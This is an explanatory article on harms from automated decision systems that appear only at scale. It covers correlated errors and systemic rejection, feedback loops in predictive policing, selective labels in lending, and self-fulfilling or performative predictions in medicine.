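# Harms of automated decision systems that appear only when they are used at scale

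## What makes a harm one that appears only at scale?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, hospitals to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, schools to identify pupils at risk of dropping out, and lenders to judge who will repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) counts anything from a regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a person, to a large language model as such a system. It reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges see a computed risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

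In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe three ways institutions develop such software. They can translate rules that people wrote, such as the conditions for a benefit, into code. They can train software to copy judgements that people used to make, as essay-grading programs do. Or they can search old data for patterns that predict an outcome and base decisions on the predictions.

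A harm appears only at scale when it has no counterpart in a single decision and arises because an institution, or a whole industry, applies one rule quickly and uniformly to very many people. By contrast, when an applicant loses a loan because a credit file lists a bankruptcy that never happened, the harm is visible in that one decision. The extent of harms that appear only at scale depends on deployment scale, which is how many cases, places and organisations a system covers and how fast it makes decisions.

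### From data to decision

The scoring of schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., described in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2017), shows the usual steps. The data were pupils' standardised test results from one year to the next. A consultancy built a model to estimate how much of a class's progress or decline was due to its teacher, allowing for factors such as poverty and learning disabilities. The output was a score that made up half of the teacher's overall evaluation. The district then dismissed teachers whose evaluations fell below a set threshold, 206 of them at the end of the 2010–11 school year.

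One of the dismissed teachers, Sarah Wysocki, had excellent reviews from her principal and from parents. Her pupils had arrived with surprisingly good test results, yet many of them struggled to read simple sentences. Newspapers later found suspicious numbers of erasures on the tests at 41 schools in the district, including one that had sent her many of her pupils. If someone had corrected those pupils' earlier answers, their scores would have dropped to their true level in her class, and the drop would have counted against her. Nobody proved that this had happened, and her dismissal stood.

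O'Neil defines a model as an abstract representation of some process, and it always leaves something out. In training, a computer fits the model to past cases. For example, a lender supplies the files of former borrowers, each marked with whether the person repaid, and the computer adjusts the weight of each fact until the scores separate those who repaid from those who didn't as well as possible. Retraining repeats this with newer records.

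Developers judge the result by its error rates, preferably on cases held back from training. For a lender, these are the share of good applicants the model rejects and the share of bad applicants it approves. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Both rates can differ greatly outside the developer's own data. Liu and colleagues cite outside tests of a widely used sepsis model, which missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

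Measuring an error rate also requires finding out afterwards whether the decisions were right. In O'Neil's comparison, baseball statisticians can check their predictions against a dozen games a day. The school district never found out whether the people it had dismissed were bad teachers.

### More harm and different harm

An error rate is measured per decision, so a natural way to estimate total harm is to multiply the harm per error by the number of errors. Much law works this way. Ohm (2018) observed in *Regulating at Scale* that penalties often multiply a fixed amount by the number of victims, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped. This assumes that an actor twice as large does twice the harm.

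In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the legal scholars McKenna and Hartzog (2026) separate the cases where this sort of sum works from those where it does not. In the first, which they call "scale is more", effects of the same kind grow with the amount of the activity, either linearly or along a curve. In the second, "scale is different", new kinds of effect appear beyond a certain amount. Their example is vaccination. Once enough people have had the vaccine, a disease stops spreading, a protection that no single injection provides. When too few have had it, more people catch the known disease, which is an effect of the first kind. But the virus also circulates widely enough to produce new variants that can infect vaccinated people too, which is an effect of the second kind.

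One technology can have both effects. A false match by a facial recognition system may get someone wrongly arrested, and a thousand false matches may do the same to a thousand people. Cameras with facial recognition on every street would also end anonymity in public, even if every match were correct.

A scale-only harm is a new kind of harm that wide or fast use creates, rather than many copies of a harm already present in one decision. The copies may well be worse in total, but they are easier to find, since a careful reviewer could in principle detect the fault in the first decision.

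McKenna and Hartzog give four ways in which scale can change a problem:

- The affected population can change. Records from some people yield patterns that a company then uses to judge others, including people who never gave it any data.
- New problems can emerge. If every automated hiring system encodes the same racial bias, separate acts of discrimination add up to exclusion from whole careers.
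- Old assumptions can fail. Collecting public web pages by software looks like reading them and taking notes, until one considers that nobody would have had the time to gather so many by hand.
- Remedies can stop working. A lawsuit that compensates one person for one injury does little about a harm that lies in the structure of a market.

They do not treat this as a general case for more regulation, because when a practice becomes common, people and firms sometimes adapt to it and the individual harm becomes rarer.

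Their article distinguishes "more" from "different" less sharply than it first appears to. They exclude cases in which quantity alone changes the balance of costs and benefits. Yet one mechanism they describe is a threshold at which small intrusions, such as manipulative screen designs, become serious enough to justify action, and that seems to be a matter of quantity. For automated decisions, the narrower reading, which leaves out such threshold cases, is more useful. This is because a close look at a small sample can reveal a harm that already exists on a small scale, but not one that has yet to arise.

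### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to an office and the staff wrongly refuse 5% of them, or 500 people. Suppose too that the errors are random, caused by things like a misread form or a tired clerk. If the 500 apply again, the staff wrongly refuse about 25 of them. After a third attempt, about one person still hasn't been accepted.

If a model with the same 5% error rate replaces the staff, it gives the same answer each time it receives the same file. All 500 applicants are therefore refused again on their second and third attempts.

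The difference shows most clearly if all 10,000 people apply twice:

| | Office with random errors | Model with fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly refused once only | 950 | 0 |
| People wrongly refused both times | 25 | 500 |

An auditor who counts errors per decision will find the two processes equally accurate. The office wrongs more people, 975 against 500, but nearly all of them are only delayed. The model shuts out the same 500 people until it or their files change.

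If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of wrongful refusal, the chance of being refused on all *k* attempts is *p* to the power *k*. If the system repeats the same error for the same person, the chance remains *p*. The same is true across organisations. A qualified applicant who tries five lenders, each with its own independent judgement and an error rate of 5%, has about three chances in ten million of being refused by all five. If the five lenders share one model with that error rate, the chance is one in twenty. Rejection by every organisation a person applies to is called systemic rejection, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

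The example is simplified. Real staff share training, forms and prejudices, so their errors are not independent. Applicants' files and models also change, so a model does not always repeat its errors. The important figure is the chance that someone wrongly refused once will be wrongly refused again, which cannot be inferred from the ordinary error rate. That chance is 5% for the imaginary office and 100% for the imaginary model, and real processes of either kind fall somewhere in between.

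A more accurate model can therefore shut out more people. A model with a 2% error rate would make 400 wrongful refusals over the two rounds, compared with the office's 1,000, but it would refuse 200 people both times, compared with the office's 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a permanent exclusion is than a delay, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### What the human process was doing

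Besides varied judgement, automation tends to remove the slowness, limited capacity and unrecorded discretion of human offices. O'Neil notes that a program can sort thousands of loan applications in a second or two. Staff would need months, and complaints about a bad rule could reach a manager before the rule had affected most applicants. An agency that can investigate only a few hundred people a year has to choose its cases, and everyone else is left alone regardless of the rules. Unrecorded discretion is the habit of taking into account facts for which the form has no box. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention an assessor who entered "no foot problems" for an amputee because the software had a field for foot problems and nothing more suitable.

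Hardly anybody designed slowness or inconsistency as a safeguard. They look like defects, and removing them is often the reason for buying the software.

Often they are defects. The same textbook chapter recounts that bureaucracies arose partly to curb the arbitrariness of individual officials, who could give different answers to two people with identical cases. Human judgement can also be uniformly prejudiced. O'Neil concedes that loan officers and hiring managers routinely excluded women and entire races. An applicant who faced the same prejudice at every bank in town was as thoroughly shut out as any of the 500 in the example. Human processes also have feedback loops, because an employer who never hires from some group never learns how well its members would have worked.

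A harm of scale counts against a system to the extent that the alternative to the system would have avoided it. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model. In pre-trial release, the alternative is the judge's own discretion. In allocating housing vouchers, it is a set of priority categories that mix several aims, including health needs, local ties and old ideas about who deserves help.

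O'Neil answers the objection that people are no better by saying that human decision-making "can evolve", while automated systems stay the same until engineers change them. A college admissions model from the early 1960s, trained largely on successful men, would still be turning women away. This argument is only half convincing, because engineers do change models, and one correction then applies to every later case, whereas persuading thousands of loan officers to change is slow. Her point is strongest where no one is looking for the error, or where the people it harms cannot report it.

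### How the idea developed

O'Neil's book, first published in 2016, brought scale into the public argument about algorithms. She named opacity, scale and damage as the three marks of a destructive model. In her account, scale turns a local nuisance into something close to law. If one bank misjudges a customer, the problem is limited to that bank, but when a credit model spreads, the same mistake affects whether the person can get a flat, a job or a car. Her argument is partly about this change in the kind of harm and partly about the number of people who suffer, and she did not separate the two.

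*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman 2021) did much to separate harms that appear only at scale from wrongs already present in a single decision. It starts with one arbitrary decision, such as a manager's choice to interview only people with purple shoelaces. After discarding other meanings of "arbitrary", Creel and Hellman use the word for a rule that fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims. The rejected applicant's complaint is then that the employer had a duty to pursue its own interests more competently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. Racial discrimination and broken promises do wrong the applicant, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

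Models learn accidental patterns from their training data. If the few graduates of some college in the data all happened to default on loans, a model may mark down every graduate of that college. This matters little if only one lender does it, because other lenders' models have different quirks and may not mark down the same people. If all lenders use the model, or build their own models from the same data, those graduates cannot borrow. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule cannot be justified. Even if a rule serves the lenders' aims, that may not be enough to justify severe exclusion.

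The wrong therefore comes from the decisions being the same, so Creel and Hellman propose varying them. When several models perform about equally well but err on different people, an organisation can pick one at random for each decision. In the example of the 10,000 applicants, this would keep the error rate near 5% but sharply reduce the number of people refused every time.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that few people would tolerate an employer who chose staff by the colour of their sneakers, even if they could apply elsewhere, because such a serious decision should show some respect for the person. If they are right, an arbitrary rule wrongs people even when only one decision-maker uses it. Being shut out of a whole market would still be a further harm, and would occur only if many decision-makers used the rule.

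### A test

McKenna and Hartzog advise lawmakers to "start with scale" by assuming from the outset that a technology will spread, instead of the usual approach of studying a single use and working outwards. Applied to a particular harm, this means asking whether it would exist if the system decided only one case, and whether it would exist if the system served only one office. If the answer to either question is no, the harm depends on scale.

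Wysocki's case shows that an error can occur at any scale while the harm it does depends on how widely the system is used. Her score was based on a class of perhaps 25 or 30 children and on earlier results that someone may have falsified. That harm would have been the same if she had been the only teacher in the programme, and the other 205 dismissals, whatever their merits, did not change its nature. But she was out of work for only a few days, because her principal and others recommended her to a school in northern Virginia, in a district that did not dismiss teachers over their pupils' test scores. If every district in the country had relied on the same score, the same error could have ended her career.

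## How can a system's decisions produce the records that seem to confirm them?

A police department that sends more patrols to a district will find more crime there, even if the district has no more crime than any other. If the department plans its next patrols from its own records, the extra finds look like a reason to go back. This is a feedback loop, a chain in which a system's decisions alter the data from which it, or its successor, learns. In the simplest kind, crime stays the same and only the record of it changes. (Decisions can also change how people behave, which is a separate mechanism.)

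The harm in such a loop comes from repetition, even when no single decision is wrong. Each patrol goes where the records show crime, and each record describes a real crime, so a reviewer who compares one day's patrol plan with the records will find no error.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer, two districts and an urn. Predictive policing is the use of software to decide from past incidents where patrols should go. In the model, the urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day has three steps:

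1. The department draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the district of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in as well.

The share of red balls is therefore both the record of where crime has occurred and the chance that the officer will visit A tomorrow.

Suppose a visit to either district has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, and the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because an earlier chief preferred to patrol A. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer makes about 600 visits to A and 400 to B, and finds about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The urn now holds about 120 red balls and 80 black ones, still a 60/40 split. Every entry is true and the new data match the old, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime. An officer who chose by tossing a fair coin would have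 found about 50 crimes in each.

The split stays at 60/40 only on average. Individual runs drift by chance, mostly early on, and then settle. The final split follows a beta distribution whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers of balls, not on the actual crime rates. When runs start with 60 and 40 balls, about 2% end with most of the patrols in B. When they start with 6 and 4, about a quarter do.

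The rates might instead differ slightly, with a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues take patrols in proportion to crime as the correct allocation, which would give B 52.4% of the visits. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each color, 52.4% of the new balls are black at first. But these raise the share of black balls in the urn, which sends the officer to B more often and makes an even larger share of the next new balls black. By the time 60% of the balls in the urn are black, about 62% of the new ones are. Because the black share of new balls is always higher than the black share of the urn, B's share of the visits rises past 52.4%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

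The proof doesn't cover how long this takes. With these rates and 50 balls of each colour at the start, an average run needs about 67,000 visits for B's share to reach 60%. That would take 184 years for a single officer making one visit a day, but under two years for a department making 100. Reaching 90% would take more than a trillion recorded crimes.

Larger differences in crime speed the process up. Discarding older records does too, because new records then count for more. Ensign and colleagues also simulated urns in which every ball had a 1% chance of vanishing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent incidents. They used two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have gone to the first district 56.7% of the time, but in simulations of 1,000 days that share converged on 100%.

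### Reports from residents, and a correction

Crimes that residents report enter the record wherever the officer happens to be, so they pull the urn back towards the true rates. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates, *x* the share of patrols that go to A, and *w* the weight of patrol finds in the data, with the remaining weight on reports. New red balls then arrive in proportion to *wxa* + (1 − *w*)*a*, and new black balls in proportion to *w*(1 − *x*)*b* + (1 − *w*)*b*. The urn settles where new balls arrive in the same proportion as those already in it. Solving for that point gives the long-run share of patrols in the district with more crime:

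| Crime rates | Patrols in proportion to crime | Patrol finds only | 90% finds, 10% reports | Half finds, half reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 62% | 54% |
| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 91% | 73% |

Giving even a small weight to reports keeps patrols from abandoning one district entirely. Some distortion remains, and it is larger when the districts' crime rates differ more, which is also when a department has the most reason to want predictions.

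The table assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral dissertation (Isaac, 2018), collects evidence that their reports, too, depend partly on what the police have been doing. Levitt found that in large American cities, a 10% rise in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. Desmond and colleagues estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers in the city beat a man named Frank Jude.

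Ensign and colleagues' correction filters the crimes that patrols find. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the record only if the two balls differ in colour. Suppose patrols go to A (red) 90% of the time and to B (black) 10% of the time, and both districts have a 10% crime rate. In 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second ball is black 10% of the time, so the department keeps about 9 of the 90 records from A. It is red 90% of the time, so the department keeps about 9 of the 10 from B. The kept records match the districts' equal crime rates.

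This throws away 82 true records out of 100. A less wasteful version keeps them all and weights each one in inverse proportion to how often patrols visit the place. Survey statisticians have long used this method for samples in which some people were more likely to be picked than others. Both versions change only the data that go into the software, so a department could apply them to a commercial product without access to its code. Ensign and colleagues tried the filter on the published algorithm of PredPol, a widely used American product, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The uncorrected predictions swung widely and missed the true ratio, while the corrected ones were still noisy but fluctuated around it.

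They concede that the correction may fail if the crimes officers discover do not reflect the true crime rate, for example because officers search people more readily in one district than in another. The correction also requires officers to visit every district at least occasionally, because if the software never sends anyone to a district, there are no discovered crimes there to reweight.

### The Oakland simulation

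The urn model explained in theory what *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) had already shown by simulation. Testing whether police records misrepresent crime requires a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac built one for drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a 2011 national health survey that asked about illicit drugs with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the city's demographics. They then estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid laid over the city.

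Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations as in the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records to produce a forecast for each day of 2011, and counted how often the algorithm would have marked each square for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' drug use was roughly equal in the survey.

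That result shows an old imbalance passing from the records into the predictions. It does not show a feedback loop, though people often cite it as proof of one. Lum and Isaac tested the loop separately, by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the additions into the next day's data. Compared with a run without the additions, the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption about how officers behave, not a measurement.

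Critics objected that PredPol works from crime reports, not arrests, and that it does not forecast drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, answers that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and that drugs were the one kind of crime for which an independent survey allowed a comparison. Later evidence has also weakened the second objection. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed millions of PredPol predictions left exposed on the open web and counted nearly 9,600 for drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, alone.

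### What happened in real departments

The best-designed field test found no sign of racial bias from the software, but it did not test the feedback loop. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler were among the founders of PredPol, a predictive policing company. Each day officers received a map with twenty small target boxes, drawn by either the algorithm or a police analyst, and did not know which had drawn them. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

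The software and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records over the months would have affected both, and a comparison between days cannot detect it. The algorithm also used reported burglaries and car thefts, where the table above suggests that a loop should be weak. One result shows how a stronger loop could start. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per crime did not rise. But in a system trained on arrests, the extra arrests would have counted as further evidence of crime in those boxes. The researchers warn that pessimism may be in order if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences as data.

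Isaac reanalysed the trial and concluded that the software had increased arrests of Black residents inside the boxes, but the evidence is weak. Isaac converted arrests into rates per 100,000 residents before testing them, which can make a handful of arrests in a small population look like a large effect. Isaac also compared arrests before and after the software arrived, but had no comparison group of districts without the software.

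The Markup's data suggest that in many places the feedback loop may have failed because police rarely acted on the predictions, so those predictions could not produce the records that would confirm them. In the 38 jurisdictions it examined, predictions fell most heavily on the areas with the most Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that released arrest data, the arrest rate in a predicted area was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions, though the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. Most departments refused to release data, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

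Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, ran PredPol's method on Baltimore's crime records for 300 simulated days. They compared it with the older practice of mapping where recent crimes cluster and sending officers there. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime, and in four of the eight scenarios residents also reported 40% of crimes.

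Both approaches tended to concentrate patrols over time. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate on average, but its patrols became less even across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios. The older method's patrols did so in six scenarios with one month of records and in three with a longer history. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the method used records of aggravated assault, and mostly towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. The drift sometimes stopped or reversed when the pattern of reported crime changed, whereas the urn moves steadily in one direction.

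Semsar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chapman and colleagues (2022) that isolates the loop. Chapman's team ran PredPol's method on artificial crimes scattered evenly and at random, so there were no real hot spots to find. After 48 simulated days, hot spots had appeared, but none formed when the team removed the feedback from patrols to data.

The mechanism is therefore well established in models, but the size of its effect in real departments is unknown. None of these field studies followed a department's records through repeated rounds of training to see whether predictions drifted away from actual crime. Such a study would need a local measure of crime independent of the police. None existed for Oakland, so Lum and Isaac had to estimate one.

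### Refusals that leave no record

In policing, the loop fills the records with confirming cases, while in lending it leaves out cases that would contradict the model. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. Likewise, a court cannot observe whether someone it kept in jail would have returned for trial. Researchers call this gap in the records selective labels, because the outcome, or label, exists only for people whom the decision-maker treated in a certain way. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe the decision as a gate through which a case must pass before it can enter the training data.

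Creel and Hellman give the example of graduates who happened to default. Suppose a lender's files contain five graduates of a small college, two of whom defaulted by bad luck. The model estimates that 40% of such graduates default, when the true rate is 5%. Next year 1,000 of them apply and the lender refuses them all, including the 950 who would have repaid. When the lender retrains the model on newer files, those files contain no new graduates of the college, so nothing contradicts the estimate.

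If the model is instead too generous to some group, the mistake corrects itself, because some members default on their loans and the next version of the model is stricter. Over time the lender discovers its wrongful approvals but not its wrongful refusals. Its error rate among borrowers may look excellent throughout, because that rate excludes the people it wrongly refused. Evaluators can partly work around the missing outcomes, but only with further assumptions.

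This kind of loop can arise only if the decision controls what gets recorded. A weather service learns whether it rained regardless of its forecast, so it can see the next day that a forecast was wrong. Pagan and colleagues point out that a model has no such loop if it retrains on outcomes that arrive regardless of its decisions.

Lenders can also learn from one another. A graduate refused by one bank may borrow from a second and repay, and the repayment may appear in a credit file that the first bank can check. This works only if the second bank judges the graduate differently.

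### Approving some doubtful cases

The direct remedy is exploration, which means approving some applicants whom the model would refuse to see whether they repay. Suppose the lender makes loans to 50 of the 1,000 graduates, chosen at random. About 20 will default if the model's estimate is right, but only two or three will if the true rate is 5%. These results are so far apart that 50 loans are enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

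The cost of the experiment depends on the true default rate. Say a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default loses it $5,000, so the lender breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. If the estimate of 40% is right, the 50 loans lose about $85,000. If the true rate is 5%, they earn about $11,000, and lending to all 1,000 graduates the next year would earn about $225,000. Counting only those two years, the experiment is worth the risk if the chance that the true rate is 5% is more than about one in four. Over a longer period, a smaller chance would be enough.

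Exploration is therefore most worthwhile where the model's estimate is based on few cases. Five past graduates are a poor basis for refusing 1,000 applicants. If 40% of 5,000 past borrowers had defaulted, further loans would teach the lender almost nothing and would cost just as much. When it retrains the model, the lender must also count each of the 50 as 20 applicants, the same weighting that corrects the urn.

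When a borrower defaults on an exploratory loan, the lender loses money, and the borrower is left with debt and a damaged credit file from an experiment they did not volunteer for. In pre-trial release, a mistaken approval may harm other people. Results can also be slow, since it can take up to five years to learn whether a five-year loan was a good one. Exploring is easier in hiring, because an employer can interview candidates from backgrounds it has rarely hired from, and a mistake then wastes an hour rather than a salary. But interviews reveal only part of what the employer wants to know, and the rest of the record still comes from the people it hires.

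### The same loop without software

Human decision-makers create these loops too. Police analysts planned patrols from biased records long before PredPol, as Lum and Isaac acknowledge. Isaac cites a case from New York City, where police in the 1990s chose to focus on minor offences. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. As police shifted their focus from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing, transit police arrests for the offence fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003, while housing police arrests rose from none in 1994 to 3,769. Anyone who treated the arrest figures as a map of marijuana use would have concluded that use had shifted to public housing.

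Software makes decisions more uniform, which removes accidental exploration. If one of a bank's 20 loan officers favors graduates of the small college, about 5% of those graduates get loans, the same share as in the deliberate experiment above. Even if that officer is acting on sentiment and against the bank's rules, the repayments go into the files, where a later manager can notice them. A single model with a fixed threshold produces no such exceptions, and neither do officers who all share the same prejudice.

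Software also makes the loop faster. A department that reviews its patrol plan once a year takes a decade to go through ten rounds, and at each review someone may ask why the figures look as they do. Software that retrains every night goes through ten rounds in ten days. But a large volume of decisions makes exploration more affordable. A lender with a million applicants a year can approve a few thousand doubtful ones with losses that are small for its size, while a credit union with 200 applicants could not absorb the losses from a comparable experiment.

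## What happens when predictions change the outcomes they predict?

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary case to show how a prediction can bring about the outcome that confirms it. A hospital uses a model to decide who may have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. The treatment is costly and risky, so the hospital excludes anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who once had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted. Newer records then show even fewer survivors among such patients, and when the developers retrain the model on those records, the predicted chance falls to 0%.

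If the 9% survival estimate was right and no such patient survives without ECMO, then every 100 patients the hospital excludes include 9 whom ECMO would have saved. All 100 die, and the records don't show which 9 could have lived. If ECMO later improves enough to save 30 in every 100, the hospital won't find out, because none of these patients gets it.

A patient with a low chance of survival may still benefit more from treatment than one with a high chance. A patient whose chance rises from 0% to 9% with ECMO gains more than one whose chance rises from 85% to 90%, but if machines are rationed by predicted survival alone, the second patient gets priority.

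Biased patrols and refused loans change which outcomes are recorded, but the ECMO rule changes the outcomes themselves. The rule is an example of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the population or outcome it predicts. Acting on such a prediction can make it more likely to come true (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-defeating). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, while a forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents it.

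Doctors made self-fulfilling predictions long before they had software. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients who die because doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model could still learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, or without seeing a prediction. But such patients become rarer as more hospitals adopt the model and follow its predictions.

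### How a harmful model can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, using a model based on how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

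Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's measured accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Survivors per 100, slow-growing tumours | Survivors per 100, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
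| The model decides | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model looks better than before because the two groups are now easier to tell apart.

A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 40 of every 100 high-risk patients have a heart attack, compared with 10 of every 100 low-risk patients. A model identifies the high-risk group, and doctors give them a drug that cuts their heart attacks to 20 per 100. The model's AUC then drops from 0.70 to 0.60, and a manager who looks only at AUC might withdraw the model.

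Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when a model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If treatment now goes only to patients with a good outlook, a rise in AUC means harm where everyone was treated before and benefit where no one was. If treatment goes only to high-risk patients, the opposite is true. In their experiment with simulated data, ordinary treatment effects were enough to produce harmful models, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The results do not yet cover real models, which use many facts and replace policies that treated some patients and not others.

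Checking calibration would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after release only if it doesn't change treatment in a way that affects outcomes. They add that researchers check calibration much less often than AUC.

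Retraining also removes this warning, because the new model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% of them survive. The centre therefore continues to withhold the treatment that would have saved another 20% of them.

One remedy is to predict survival under each treatment, here 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. Records alone can't supply both numbers unless they include every fact that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Randomised trials can, but they often have too few patients or too little detail about each one.

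### When a successful warning spoils the data

Self-defeating predictions also cause errors in the next model. Suppose that half of the patients with some warning sign die without extra treatment and 20% die with it, and that doctors give the treatment when the predicted risk of death exceeds 30%. A model trained on old records predicts 50%, so doctors treat these patients and 20% die. A model retrained on the new records predicts 20%, so doctors stop giving the treatment and the death rate returns to 50%.

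Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), using data from 130,000 real intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated the doctors' responses, varying how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of the cases it was meant to find, then measured its specificity, the share of other patients for whom it correctly raised no alarm.

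A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% specificity after one round of retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% specificity when it was trained on records from a period when doctors were already using a model for kidney injury. When the two models ran side by side, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, so installing one model can make another less accurate even if the hospital never retrains it. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced care.

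This also makes some poor test results harder to interpret. The sepsis model that did poorly in outside tests may be bad, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model can also score badly after release because it helped the patients it flagged.

### Stable models and optimal models

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and make it wrong. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon answered in 1954 that at least one forecast will still come true after it is published if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

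Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) stands for the distribution of the data, meaning how common each kind of case is, once the model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Training looks for a low average loss, where the loss is a penalty for each wrong prediction. Two kinds of model then deserve separate names:

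- A **stable** model has the lowest average loss of all models on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An **optimal** model has the lowest average loss when each model faces the data that it would produce.

For example, a lender might predict a single default rate, θ%, for all its borrowers and charge more interest when θ is higher. If it predicted no defaults and charged its lowest interest rate, 10% of borrowers would default. Each additional percentage point of predicted risk makes loans more expensive and raises the actual default rate by half a point, so the actual rate is (10 + εθ)%, with ε = 0.5.

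The stable prediction is 20%, because predicting 20% leads to a default rate of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20%. The observed default rate matches the prediction exactly, even though the prediction causes half of the defaults. If the loss is the squared error, with a default counting as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average loss is 0.16. If the lender predicted 0%, 10% of borrowers would still default, but the average loss would be only 0.10. Predicting 0% is optimal here because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer people default.

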